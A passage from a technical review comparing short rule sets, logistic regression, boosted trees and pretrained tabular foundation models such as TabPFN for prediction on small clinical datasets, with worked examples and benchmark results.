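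AUC also does not capture some differences that matter to patients. Of the 71 studies, 56 did not address calibration, and only one assessed whether using the model would lead to better decisions. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also considers stability. If a team repeats the same procedure on another sample of the same size, the new model may give the same patient a very different risk, even if its AUC barely changes. Small samples make this worse for every method, including regression. Hu and colleagues cite a review in which 73% of regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

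*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025), a review of models for stroke patients, reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine-learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different studies with different patients, so the means are a weak comparison, but the wider range for machine learning is what one would expect from flexible models on small samples.

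Hu and colleagues conclude that the debate over models distracts from the more useful task of improving the data. They want health systems to invest in consistent definitions, complete records and new kinds of measurement, and argue that no algorithm can repair errors in the records it learns from. They also point out that analysts with smaller samples have to rely more on experts to choose the features, which is a first step towards using clinicians' own rules.

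Their article is a viewpoint with no new experiment. Its advice is sensible whichever model an analyst prefers, but better data could also change which model predicts best. Noise in the outcomes makes models perform more alike, as explained in the section on near-ties, and Hu and colleagues list a strong signal as one condition for machine learning to do well. Cleaner records might therefore help black boxes more than simple models, at least where there are enough patients.

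### A cohort with ten events

*Clinically Significant ISUP Upgrading in the Multiparametric MRI Era* (Condoiu, Baloi and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 men who had a prostate biopsy and then surgery, to predict when the biopsy had underestimated how aggressive the cancer was. The models used only the 64 men with a low-grade biopsy, and surgery revealed a higher-grade cancer in ten of them.

A logistic regression with two features had a cross-validated AUC of 0.756. The features were the share of biopsy samples that contained cancer and the blood level of PSA, a prostate protein, divided by prostate volume. Boosted trees scored 0.667, a random forest 0.661 and a support vector machine 0.381, which is worse than guessing.

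Ten events are too few to rank the models reliably. The ten men who had the event form 540 pairs with the other 54, and each of the ten appears in a tenth of those pairs. Moving one of the ten from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top would raise its AUC by 0.1, more than the gap between the regression and the boosted trees. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the regression's AUC at about 0.57 to 0.94. The study's standard deviation is only 0.010, but it reflects different splits of the same 64 men.

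The comparison also favoured the two-feature regression. Condoiu and colleagues call its features "predetermined", but they had selected them with a penalised regression on the outcomes of the same 64 men, including the test patients in each fold. The competing models used ten features, with about one event for each. One of them, the elastic net, is itself a penalised logistic regression, and it was among the weaker models. The winning model therefore probably did better because it had only two well-chosen features. A fairer test would repeat the selection inside each fold, or give the boosted trees the same two features.

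Condoiu and colleagues describe the comparison as hypothesis-generating and say that complex models could be expected to fail with so few events. The study illustrates why an analyst with ten events should consider very few features. It cannot show that regression is better than boosting for this problem, and it did not test rules.

### Rule lists for brain tumours

*Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction* (Charlton, Poon and colleagues, 2021) tested rules on 1,018 patients, 443 of whom died within a year of diagnosis. The data had 19 features, or about 23 deaths per feature. Splitting each feature into yes/no categories produced 94 of them, with fewer than five deaths per category.

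They tried two kinds of rule list. A Bayesian rule list favours short lists of short rules through its prior. A falling rule list must also put its rules in order of decreasing probability, here the probability of surviving a year. One of the falling lists, reworded, is short enough to apply at a bedside:

```
IF uniform tumour tissue AND normal daily functioning: 98% survive
ELSE IF tumour fully removed AND no earlier cancer:    93%
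ELSE IF aged 44 or younger:                            86%
ELSE IF benign meningioma:                             83%
ELSE IF fully active after surgery:                    66%
ELSE:                                                  26%
```

The researchers used nested cross-validation with three different random splits, and averaged the results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule list | 75.8% | 0.759 |
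| Falling rule list | 78.2% | 0.784 |
| Logistic regression | 80.5% | 0.804 |
| Random forest | 80.7% | 0.805 |
| Support vector machine | 80.9% | 0.808 |

Charlton and colleagues call the loss minimal, noting that the falling list was within one standard deviation of the best model. But the spread between folds is weak evidence about the difference between two models tested on the same patients. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% to 20% of 1,018 patients, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±2 to ±3 points. The falling list's deficit of 2.7 points is therefore borderline, while the Bayesian list's deficit of 5.1 points is probably real. Neither list would pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points.

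The rules also had a small advantage. Charlton and colleagues used the whole dataset to find which way of dividing age and other continuous features into categories suited the Bayesian rule list. All the models then used those categories.

The restriction to a short list reduced accuracy. Readability in general does not explain the deficit, because logistic regression did as well as the forest. The study groups regression with the black boxes, and its 94 weights are a lot to read, but it is still a simple sum. Scarcity did not obviously help the rules. Charlton and colleagues mention that on the stroke data for which the Bayesian rule list was invented, a dataset more than 12 times as large, the list was only about 2% worse than a forest. If small samples favoured rules, one might expect the smaller dataset to have the smaller gap, though the two diseases may differ in other ways.

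The list also changed with the training data, so each of the five folds produced a different one, though many rules recurred. A hospital that adopted one list would be choosing among several that fit about equally well. Some features, such as a patient's condition after surgery, are unknown at diagnosis, which limits when any of these models could be used. Within those limits, the study shows that half a dozen rules can come within a few points of a black-box model on about a thousand patients.

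### Thousands of genes and few patients

Measurements of gene activity are an extreme case of scarcity, with thousands of features and often fewer than a hundred patients. One kind of rule was designed for such data. A top-scoring pair compares two genes within the same patient:

```
IF gene A is less active than gene B THEN cancer
OTHERWISE no cancer
```

To find the pair, the algorithm checks every two genes and picks the pair whose order differs most between the classes. *The ordering of expression among a few genes* (2009) gives the score as

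Δ = |P(A < B in class 1) − P(A < B in class 2)|

Suppose gene A is less active than gene B in 18 of 20 patients with cancer and in 3 of 20 without. The score Δ is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The rule correctly identifies 90% of the patients with cancer and 85% of those without. The average of these two rates is 87.5%, which equals (1 + Δ)/2, so the pair with the highest score has the highest average on the training data.

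The rule has no cutoff to estimate and no settings to tune. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* (2006) points out that the rule also gives the same answer after any rescaling that preserves the order of a patient's measurements, which is useful when laboratories process samples differently.

The search can still overfit, because 5,000 genes form about 12.5 million pairs. If every comparison were a coin flip, about 24 pairs would separate 20 patients perfectly, but with 40 patients, even one perfect pair would be very unlikely. Starting from fewer genes also helps. *A simple and reproducible breast cancer prognostic test* (2013) began with 70 genes from an existing test, which left 2,415 pairs to compare in 78 training samples.

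The single best pair can change when a few patients enter or leave the training set. In 2005, Tan and colleagues (not the team that developed FIGS) proposed k-TSP, which lets several pairs vote. The algorithm takes the best pair, removes both genes, finds the best pair among the rest, and repeats this until it has k pairs. *Classification across gene expression microarray studies* (2009) explains that using each gene only once protects the vote from a faulty measurement of one gene. The study also tried letting a very informative gene appear in several pairs.

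Tan and colleagues tested k-TSP on 19 datasets of human cancers. *Applications of gene pair methods in clinical research* (2025) reports that it did as well as support vector machines and better than decision trees, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. This is the best result for short rules against a black box among the medical studies here, and it comes from the setting with the fewest patients per feature. However, Tan and colleagues were testing a method they had proposed, and small cancer datasets leave wide intervals around each score.

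A later test by other researchers had more mixed results. *Microarray-based cancer prediction using single genes* (2011) compared the single top-scoring pair with rules that use only one gene, on 11 cancer datasets. The pair's accuracy ranged from 99% on melanoma to 47% on one of two breast cancer datasets, and averaged 80.0%, against 79.8% and 79.7% for two versions of the one-gene rule. On lymphoma the pair scored 57% and the one-gene rules 74% and 71%, but on the other breast cancer dataset the pair scored higher, with 75% against 63% and 69%. The comparison did not include k-TSP, so it does not replicate the match with support vector machines. It suggests, though, that much of the pair rule's success came from datasets in which one gene was enough.

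## Do pretrained tabular models outperform rules on small data?

Every black box in the comparisons so far learned only from the table at hand. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on millions of other tables, and it takes the rows of a new table as input without retraining. On small tables, these networks now usually predict better than boosted trees, additive models and linear models, although the differences in AUC can be tiny. The main benchmarks do not include rule sets, so the evidence about rules is indirect.

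### How a prior-data fitted network works

Most tabular foundation models are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The best known is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. Building and using a PFN takes three steps.

1. **Draw synthetic tables.** A program draws a random web of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and picks some of the resulting variables as features and one as the label. It repeats this millions of times. The distribution from which it draws the tables is the prior.
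2. **Train a network to predict hidden labels.** The program hides the labels of some rows in each table. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, receives the whole table and outputs a probability for each hidden label. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss, which is −ln(p) if the network gave the true label a probability of p.
3. **Apply it to a real table.** The weights now stay fixed. An analyst enters the 100 labelled patients together with the features of a new patient, and the network returns a risk for the new patient.

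*TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on a recent version of TabPFN, describes how the network calculates a patient's risk. The network gives every training patient a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up the weights of the patients who were ill. For a new patient who has a fever and is breathless, suppose patients 1 and 2 in the pneumonia table get weights of 0.40 and 0.35, and the rest goes to patients without pneumonia. The predicted risk is then 75%. An analyst could print these weights, but a network with 53 million parameters produces them, so the model is still a black box.

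A PFN can run with its default settings, which helps when data is scarce because the analyst does not have to use a few dozen rows to choose a tree depth or a penalty.

### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

A hypothetical prior with only two diseases illustrates what the network learns. Half of the synthetic tables describe a disease that 80% of feverish patients have, and the other half describe one that 20% have. Each table contains a few labelled patients with a fever and one more whose label is hidden.

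Among tables with one labelled patient, who is ill, 80% describe the common disease, so the hidden patient is ill in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If a table has three labelled patients and all are ill, the chance that it describes the common disease is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%, and the hidden patient is ill 79% of the time. A network minimises its average log loss by predicting exactly these probabilities, 68% and 79%. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities when the prior treats the two diseases as equally likely.

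In general, the best prediction averages over every process t that could have produced the table:

P(label | new case, table) = sum over t of P(label | new case, t) × P(t | table)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves that no predictor has a lower average log loss than this distribution on tables drawn from the prior. Any other predictor's loss is higher by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and this distribution, a measure of how much the two differ that is zero only if they are identical. Training therefore pushes the network towards the posterior predictive distribution but does not guarantee that it gets there.

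To test how closely a PFN matches the Bayesian answer, Hülskamp and colleagues built a prior for which a slow sampling method can approximate that answer. The PFN did slightly worse than the sampling method. When they drew the sizes of the pretraining tables uniformly, so that few tables were small, the gap appeared mainly on small tables. A PFN for scarce data therefore needs many small tables in its pretraining.

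The prior brings in knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. It has the same role as the weights P(h) in Wilson's bound, which let an analyst favour some models before seeing the data without ruling out the others. Developers also adjust the prior by experiment. For *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), they trained about 100 networks with different settings, including those of the prior, and scored them on a set of validation tables. They then used the previous TabPFN to predict the scores of 10,000 other combinations, a small-data problem with about 100 rows and 50 features.

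### When the prior does not fit

Suppose half of feverish patients have a real disease, and the two-disease network receives data on 100 labelled patients, 52 of whom are ill. These data are 4⁴ = 256 times as likely under the common disease as under the other, so the network predicts a risk of 80%. Counting the ill patients would give 52%. More patients would not solve the problem, because a risk of 50% is not among the possibilities the network learned.

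TabPFN's prior is far broader, but the same kind of error can occur. *SelectPFN* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the influence of a PFN's prior may not disappear even as the table grows. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study, suggests that the prior may contain too few tables in which many features each have a modest linear effect. Clinical outcomes often follow this pattern, which is one reason logistic regression does well in medicine.

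### From TabPFN to the 2026 leaderboard

The first TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. The second version, published in *Nature* in 2025, worked on up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. According to *TabPFN-3*, it was the first tabular foundation model to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *Tabular Machine Learning*, from the benchmark-tracking website Codesota, reports that it beat ensembles tuned for four hours in 2.8 seconds.

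TabPFN-2.5 followed in November 2025. On classification tables with at most 10,000 rows and 500 features, it beat the boosted-tree program XGBoost every time, but XGBoost ran with its default settings.

The TabArena leaderboard gives the older models a better chance by tuning them and averaging over several settings. Erickson and colleagues convert its results into Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another:

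chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo of A − Elo of B)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition. The table shows part of the leaderboard as Codesota copied it on 10 June 2026. All the models except TabPFN-3 were tuned and averaged.

| Model | Elo | Chance that TabPFN-3 beats it |
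|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (default settings) | 1673 | – |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1433 | 80% |
| EBM | 1272 | 91% |
| Random forest | 1171 | 95% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 98% |

The EBM came 16th of the 18 entries, and the linear model came last. The EBM ranked above the random forest and would be expected to beat it 64% of the time. A readable model therefore beat one black box here, but not the best black boxes.

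These ratings cover all 51 datasets. On the 36 small ones, TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1642 and LightGBM 1389, which implies an 81% chance that TabPFN-3 beats LightGBM. "Small" here means 500 to 10,000 training rows, so many of these datasets are larger than those considered in this report.

By November 2026, newer networks had overtaken TabPFN-3. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from that month, reproduces a leaderboard of 99 methods on which Nvidia's Kumo-Tabular ranks first with a rating of 1957, ahead of LimiX-2 (1948), TabPFN-3.5 (1859) and TabPFN-3 (1626). First place is uncertain, since *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) gives its own model an interval of 1862 to 2124, and *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reports that Amazon's network leads the single models. The top networks' lead over interpretable models is much clearer. On a September 2026 leaderboard in *LimiX-2* (2026), LimiX-2 had a rating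 of 1963 and the tuned and averaged EBM 1253, so LimiX-2 would be expected to beat the EBM 98% of the time.

Erickson and colleagues disclose that several people who work on TabArena also develop models ranked on it, including TabPFN. The code and results are public, so others can check them.

### Why an Elo gap does not give the accuracy gap

Like average ranks, Elo ratings don't measure how large each win is. TabArena also reports "improvability", the average percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset is lower than a given model's error. In September it was 3.6% for LimiX-2 and 11.8% for TabPFN-3. If the best AUC on a dataset were 0.900 (an error of 0.100) and both models matched their average improvability, LimiX-2 would have an AUC of 0.896 and TabPFN-3 an AUC of 0.887. LimiX-2's lead of 332 Elo points, equivalent to an 87% chance of beating TabPFN-3, would then be a difference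 of less than 0.01 in AUC.

A large Elo gap can be misleading on small tables. In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, a test by the consultancy AIMultiple, compared 13 models on 19 datasets. Over all the datasets, TabPFN-3.5 had an Elo of 1363 and logistic regression 554, which implies that TabPFN-3.5 would win 99% of the time. But on the tables with at most 1,000 rows and only numerical features, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.912 and TabPFN-3.5 had 0.918. Eight of the nine foundation models scored between 0.915 and 0.920, and the ninth, LimiX-2, scored 0.937.

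On the three small tables that also had categorical features, such as a patient's blood group, logistic regression averaged 0.775 and the foundation models about 0.93. One table, an artificial puzzle called monks-problems-2, may account for most of that gap. In it, a case is positive if exactly two of its six features take their first value. A linear model can hardly express this pattern, and eight foundation models tied for first place. If those eight had perfect scores and logistic regression did no better than chance, then on the other two tables logistic regression averaged about 0.91 and the foundation models about 0.90.

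The puzzle would also be hard for a short rule set, which would need 15 rules, one for each pair of features, with six conditions per rule. The puzzle shows that a PFN can use a few hundred rows to find a pattern that few readable models can express. But clinical outcomes rarely follow such an exact formula.

Kalelioğlu ran all models on default settings, which favours the foundation models, and used only three tables per group, too few for firm conclusions. The results still show why readers need the scores as well as the ratings.

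### Tests with fewer than 500 examples

TabArena excludes tables with fewer than 500 training rows. *When Data Is Scarce* (van Leeuwen and van Erp, 2026) tested PFNs on tables below that size in two ways.

They first generated artificial data and compared the PFNs with parametric models, which have a fixed formula and a few unknown numbers to estimate. These models were correctly specified, meaning that their formula matched the process that generated the data, and each had a prior for its unknown numbers. For example, if the outcomes came from a logistic regression, the competing model would be a logistic regression with a prior belief about its weights. The researchers measured how informative that prior had to be for the model to predict as well as a PFN. The PFNs were competitive even when the priors were strong and well calibrated.

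This is a demanding test, because a real analyst rarely knows the right formula, let alone roughly the right weights. It is also relevant to the case for short rules, which can do well on small samples because they act as strong priors (see the section on extreme priors). A PFN also has a prior, and it can express far more patterns.

In the second test, van Leeuwen and van Erp drew small samples from TabArena's datasets. The PFNs still beat traditional regression and tree-based methods on both classification and numeric outcomes, so it is unlikely that they lead on TabArena only because its tables have at least 500 rows.

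*Beyond IID* supports this with complete small datasets. In its benchmark of 142 datasets, the foundation models dominated tuned competitors in the group with 100 to 1,000 training rows. For tables with fewer than 500 rows, the researchers tuned with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, because the usual eight folds led to worse choices of settings.

The same study found that foundation models did less well on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. After the researchers controlled for other dataset properties, only grouping and very large table size clearly hurt the models' ranking. A PFN that does well in cross-validation at one hospital may therefore have less of an advantage at another.

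### Twelve clinical tasks

The results in medicine are less impressive. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compares TabPFN with twelve established methods on twelve yes/no outcomes, such as survival and metastasis. The cohorts ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best established method in only two tasks, and most differences in AUC were within ±0.02. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times as long.

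If all 13 methods were equally good, TabPFN would come first in only about one task out of 13. It could therefore be a better choice than any other single method and still lose to the best of the other twelve in most tasks.

The small differences in AUC are better evidence that TabPFN adds little here. These differences are compatible with TabPFN's high ranking on TabArena, because a model can win most comparisons by less than 0.02 AUC. Noise in the outcomes may also have narrowed the gaps. But the smallest cohort had 788 patients, so the benchmark does not show how TabPFN would compare on 100 patients, where its prior should matter more.

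*TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026), a broader biomedical benchmark, was more favourable to foundation models. It covers 23 models and 94 datasets, from health records to gene activity. Foundation models were the strongest family overall, but their advantage depended on the type of data, and boosted trees and tuned neural networks remained highly competitive.

### When trees still win

mindfulmodeler's blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* looks for a pattern in the results of TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks with 100 to 150,000 rows. The latest foundation models won about 83% of the time. They did best on tables with fewer than 44,000 rows and less than 15% categorical features. Boosted trees tended to win on smaller tables with many categorical features and on larger two-class tables.

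The benchmark's creators express these conditions as a small decision tree, a readable model that predicts when black boxes do well. If they fitted it to the 189 results, as the blogger assumes, its cutoffs are uncertain, like those of any tree fitted to a small table. Kalelioğlu's results also go against these conditions. On his three small tables with categorical features, the foundation models had slightly higher AUCs (0.928 to 0.935) than boosted trees (0.918 for XGBoost).

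Even where boosted trees outperform pretrained tabular models, a short rule set may not, because data that hundreds of trees can model well may still be too complex for five rules.

### What this means for rule sets

Some of these studies included readable models, but none reports a result for a short rule set:

| Study | Rows | Readable models |
|---|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues | at least 500 for training | EBM, linear models |
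| *Beyond IID* | at least 100 for training | linear models |
| Van Leeuwen and van Erp | fewer than 500 | regression |
| Kalelioğlu | 435 to 48,800 | logistic regression |
| mindfulmodeler, on TabBench V2 | 100 to 150,000 | none |

The likely ranking has to come from combining studies. PFNs usually beat boosted trees and logistic regression on small tables, and short rule lists usually do somewhat worse than those two models, as in the brain-tumour study. A PFN would therefore probably beat a short rule set on most small tables. The gap could be several points of accuracy, or almost nothing if the outcome is very noisy or a few features carry most of the information.

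An analyst can quickly compare a PFN with a rule learner on a particular table, because a PFN needs no tuning and usually runs in seconds on a few hundred rows. Running both on the same cross-validation folds gives an estimate of how much less accurate the rules are, though with 100 patients that estimate can easily be off by several points. The analyst might also use the PFN to produce better rules, as in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026), which a later section discusses.

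## Which ways of learning rules cope best with few examples?

On tables of up to 1,000 rows, methods that average many rules have predicted better than methods that produce one short list. Every rule learner searches through many candidate rules, so each needs some protection against rules that fit the training data by chance.

### Growing and pruning one rule at a time

RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, builds its rules in sequence:

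1. It sets aside a third of the rows.
2. On the other two thirds, it adds conditions to a rule one at a time until the rule covers no negative cases.
3. It deletes conditions that do not help on the rows it set aside.
4. It removes the cases that the finished rule covers and starts on the next rule.

At the end, it goes back and tries to improve each rule. Researchers call this approach covering, or separate-and-conquer.

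Pruning on held-out rows reduces variance but leaves fewer rows for growing rules. With 60 patients, 15 of them ill, RIPPER would grow its first rule on about ten ill patients and prune it on about five. Later rules would use even fewer. RIPPER also searches greedily, picking the condition that looks best at each step without checking whether another would lead to a better rule.

### A price for every rule

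CORELS and GOSDT, introduced earlier, search for the best whole model. For rule lists, *Fairwashing* (2019) describes the quantity that CORELS minimises:

cost = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

GOSDT does the same for trees but counts leaves. The penalty λ is the price of a rule.

Suppose a list of two rules misclassifies 15 of 100 patients. Neither rule covers 80 of the patients, so the list predicts "healthy" for them by default, but 12 of them are ill. A third rule with four conditions would correctly predict "ill" for four of those 12 and cover nobody else among the 80. Adding it would cut the errors from 15 to 11.

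| λ | Cost with two rules | Cost with three rules | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.14 | kept |
| 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.20 | kept |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.26 | dropped |

A rule stays if λ is below the share of patients it corrects. For a rule that corrects four patients, that share is 0.04 in a table of 100 and 0.004 in a table of 1,000. A fixed λ of 0.01 therefore accepts the rule in the small table and rejects it in the large one, although the evidence for it is no stronger in the small table.

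Whether four patients are enough depends on how many rules the algorithm tried. Ten yes/no features allow 3,360 possible four-condition rules. If the features were coin flips, unrelated to illness among the 80 patients, on average 0.2 of those rules would cover exactly four patients, all ill. With 20 such features, there would be 77,520 rules, and about four would do so. An analyst with more features therefore needs a higher λ, and usually has to choose it by cross-validation.

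The penalty also speeds up the search. A rule cannot correct more cases than it covers, so a rule that applies to only four of 100 patients can lower the error rate by at most 0.04, which is less than the penalty for adding it when λ = 0.05. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) uses this and other bounds to discard partial lists together with all their extensions. When CORELS finishes, it has proved that no list has a lower penalized error on the training data, but this does not guarantee that the list will predict new cases well.

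A penalty can also be too high. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that GOSDT's developers set λ to 1/8, for example, to get at most eight leaves. For a perfect eight-leaf tree, the error plus penalty is then 0 + 8 × 1/8 = 1. For a single leaf that always predicts the more common class, it is at most 0.5 + 1/8 = 0.625, so the algorithm would reject the perfect tree.

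Limiting a rule set's total size avoids having to choose a penalty for complexity, though the analyst still has to choose the limit. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) counts one unit for each rule plus one for each condition, and caps the total. The two-rule pneumonia set would use six units. In a comparison with three other recent methods on 15 datasets, this method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven, and none of the others did so on more than two. When tuned for accuracy, it was competitive with RIPPER.

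### Letting the number of candidates set the price

Description-length methods measure a rule set by the number of bits needed to state it and then to state the training labels with its help:

total length = −log₂ P(rules) − log₂ P(labels | rules)

Because more probable messages get shorter codes, the rule set with the shortest total code also has the highest Bayesian posterior probability. Bayesian rule lists, whose prior favours short lists, therefore make the same trade-off between simplicity and fit to the data.

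In the example above, a simple code could use log₂(3,360) = 11.7 bits to name one four-condition rule. If the new rule predicts a risk of 5/6, it shortens the description of the 80 labels by only 10.8 bits, so it is narrowly rejected. A rule that covered eight ill patients and predicted a risk of 9/10 would shorten the description by about 25 bits and be kept. With 20 features, naming the rule takes 16.2 bits, because the number of bits rises with the number of candidate rules, as it should.

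Yang (2024) builds rule sets this way in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* and stresses that there is no penalty to tune. This is useful with 50 patients, too few for reliable cross-validation. The choice of code still affects which rules the method keeps. If the code had made four-condition rules one bit shorter, the method would have kept the rule that covers four patients.

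*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) tested a detailed version of this idea with as few as one training example. Its 30 tasks included a game with a hidden rule and the classification of toy trains. The study compared this method of scoring rules with a rival that added one point for each element of a rule and one for each error. It used both scores to choose from the same 10,000 random rule sets, so any difference in accuracy came from the scoring.

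The message-length score was significantly more accurate at all eight training sizes, from 1 to 500 examples. The gain was largest with a single example, at 6.8 points (standard error 2.4), and exceeded 4 points at five of the eight sizes. With one example, much of the gain came from a prior that favoured more general concepts. Replacing it with a uniform prior lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but made no significant difference at larger sizes.

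The message-length score works with few examples because it also counts the bits needed to specify which examples appear. Suppose we want to find a hidden property of the numbers 0 to 9, and the examples 2, 3 and 5 all have it. The rule "the number is prime" allows four numbers, so specifying these three takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The rule "every number has it" allows all ten, so specifying them takes log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits. Neither rule makes an error, but the more specific one gets a better score.

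These results may not carry over to medicine. When Sharma and colleagues added noise to the labels, or used real data on Alzheimer's drugs, the two ways of scoring rules did not differ significantly. The experiment also included no black-box model.

### Does an exhaustive search overfit?

A greedy algorithm searches far fewer models than an optimal one, which might protect it from finding patterns that exist only by chance. Researchers have raised this objection to optimal trees since at least 1995. Van der Linden and colleagues tested it by comparing optimal trees with CART's greedy ones on 109 two-class datasets, each with at least 250 rows.

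The sizes of both the optimal trees and the CART trees were tuned by cross-validation. With the same limit on depth, optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees by 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART with no depth limit was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. The main benefit of optimal search was therefore a smaller tree for the same accuracy.

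Researchers trained optimal trees on small parts of three large datasets. With a fixed depth limit of three and without tuning, the trees overfitted and did worse than CART at the same depth. After tuning, they did better than CART. All the tuning methods tested, such as limiting the number of splits or penalizing each leaf, gave about the same accuracy.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested smaller samples in simulations with as few as 50 rows. When a tree of depth three generated the labels without noise, optimal trees were more accurate than CART at every size below 1,000 rows, but this setup favors a search for small trees. When a linear formula generated the labels with little noise, CART without a depth limit was more accurate. The tests with noisy labels used 1,000 rows. The study shows that a tuned optimal search is safe on a few hundred rows, but not whether it is safe on 50 noisy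 ones. The researchers list having many samples among the conditions that suit optimal trees.

### Sums of small trees

Part of a tree's variance comes from its shape. Suppose three yes/no risk factors each raise the risk of illness by a fixed amount. A single tree needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves to represent this, and with 80 patients each leaf holds ten on average. Three trees with one split each need six leaves in total, and each leaf holds about 40 patients because every tree uses all 80. A risk estimated from 40 patients has half the standard error of one estimated from ten.

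FIGS, the method of Tan and colleagues, builds such sums. At each step, it calculates the part of the outcome that the current trees don't explain. It then tries splitting each leaf of every tree and starting a new one, and keeps the split that reduces the squared error most. It stops when it reaches a limit on the total number of splits. If the risk factors act only in combination, FIGS can keep growing a single tree, but then it loses this advantage.

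A variant called G-FIGS is designed for subgroups with little data, such as age groups. Fitting separate rules for infants would discard what the model could learn from older children. G-FIGS instead estimates the probability that each child belongs to the group, given the child's other features, and weights each child's data by that probability. In three studies of paediatric emergencies, it improved specificity (the share of children without the condition whom the model correctly clears) by more than 3% over plain FIGS at the same sensitivity.

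### Pulling small leaves towards larger groups

Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, reduce variance without changing any rule. They keep the finished tree and adjust only the risk in each leaf, by pulling it towards the averages of the larger groups from which the leaf was split:

adjusted risk = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)/(1 + λ/N₀) + (m₂ − m₁)/(1 + λ/N₁) + …

Here m₀ is the average outcome in the whole training set, m₁ is the average after the first split on the path, and so on down to the leaf. N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of patients in the groups before the first and second splits. λ is the strength of the shrinkage, not the penalty for adding a rule.

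In the pneumonia tree, 40% of all ten patients were ill, as were 75% of the four patients over 65 and both of the two who also had a fever. With λ = 10, the adjusted risk for that last leaf is

0.40 + 0.35/(1 + 10/10) + 0.25/(1 + 10/4) = 0.65

The leaf for younger patients with a fever and breathlessness contains only patient 2. Its risk also starts at 100%, but shrinkage lowers it to 50%. The original tree gives both leaves the same risk, while the adjusted tree ranks the leaf with more patients higher. Such changes in ranking can raise the AUC without changing the tree's questions or branches.

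Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on eight classification datasets of 270 to 6,172 rows. It raised the AUC of 15-leaf trees by an average of 6.2% for CART, 6.5% for pruned CART and 8% for C4.5. These gains are relative, so 6.2% would raise an AUC from 0.70 to 0.74. The gains tended to be larger on smaller datasets and for larger trees, which suggests that a four-leaf tree would gain less. GOSDT's trees improved slightly or not at all.

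The adjustment is equivalent to ridge regression with one feature per split, so it is another example of a soft preference reducing variance. It leaves the tree just as readable, so there is little reason not to use it on a small tree. However, it also improved random forests, so it does not necessarily narrow the accuracy gap between single trees and black-box models.

### When a few patients change the rules

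Two rule sets can predict equally well but use different features. In the pneumonia table, the rule "if over 65 then pneumonia" classifies only one more patient correctly than the fever rule, and without patient 4 the two rules are equally accurate. An algorithm could then return either one, and a reader might conclude that age matters most or that fever does, depending on which rule it returned.

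Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, measure this instability by comparing the rules learned from two samples:

stability = 2 × (rules in both lists) / (rules in first list + rules in second list)

If lists of four and six rules have three in common, their stability is 6/10 = 0.6. Identical lists score 1.

SIRUS, their algorithm, is designed to keep this number high. It grows thousands of shallow trees on random resamples of the table and cuts each numerical feature only at ten-percent steps of its distribution, so that nearly identical rules such as "over 64" and "over 65" don't count as different. It then keeps the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees and drops redundant ones. The prediction is the plain average of the risks that the remaining rules give.

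Bénard and colleagues compared it with other rule learners on 19 datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. Thirteen of these have at most 1,000 rows and results for every method. Averaging the published figures over those 13 gives:

| Method | Rules | Stability | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 4 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian rule list | 4 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| CART | 8 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| SIRUS | 15 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
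| RuleFit | 20 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | – | – | 0.87 |

RuleFit takes rules from boosted trees and combines them in a weighted sum. It came closest to the forest's accuracy, but typically fewer than a third of its rules reappeared from one fold to the next. SIRUS was slightly less accurate, but its rules were much more stable. It matched the forest on two heart-disease datasets, but its AUC was 0.13 lower on a table of 208 sonar readings. On average, its AUC was about 0.04 below the forest's on these 13 tables and 0.05 below on the five larger ones, so the gap was not clearly smaller when there were fewer rows.

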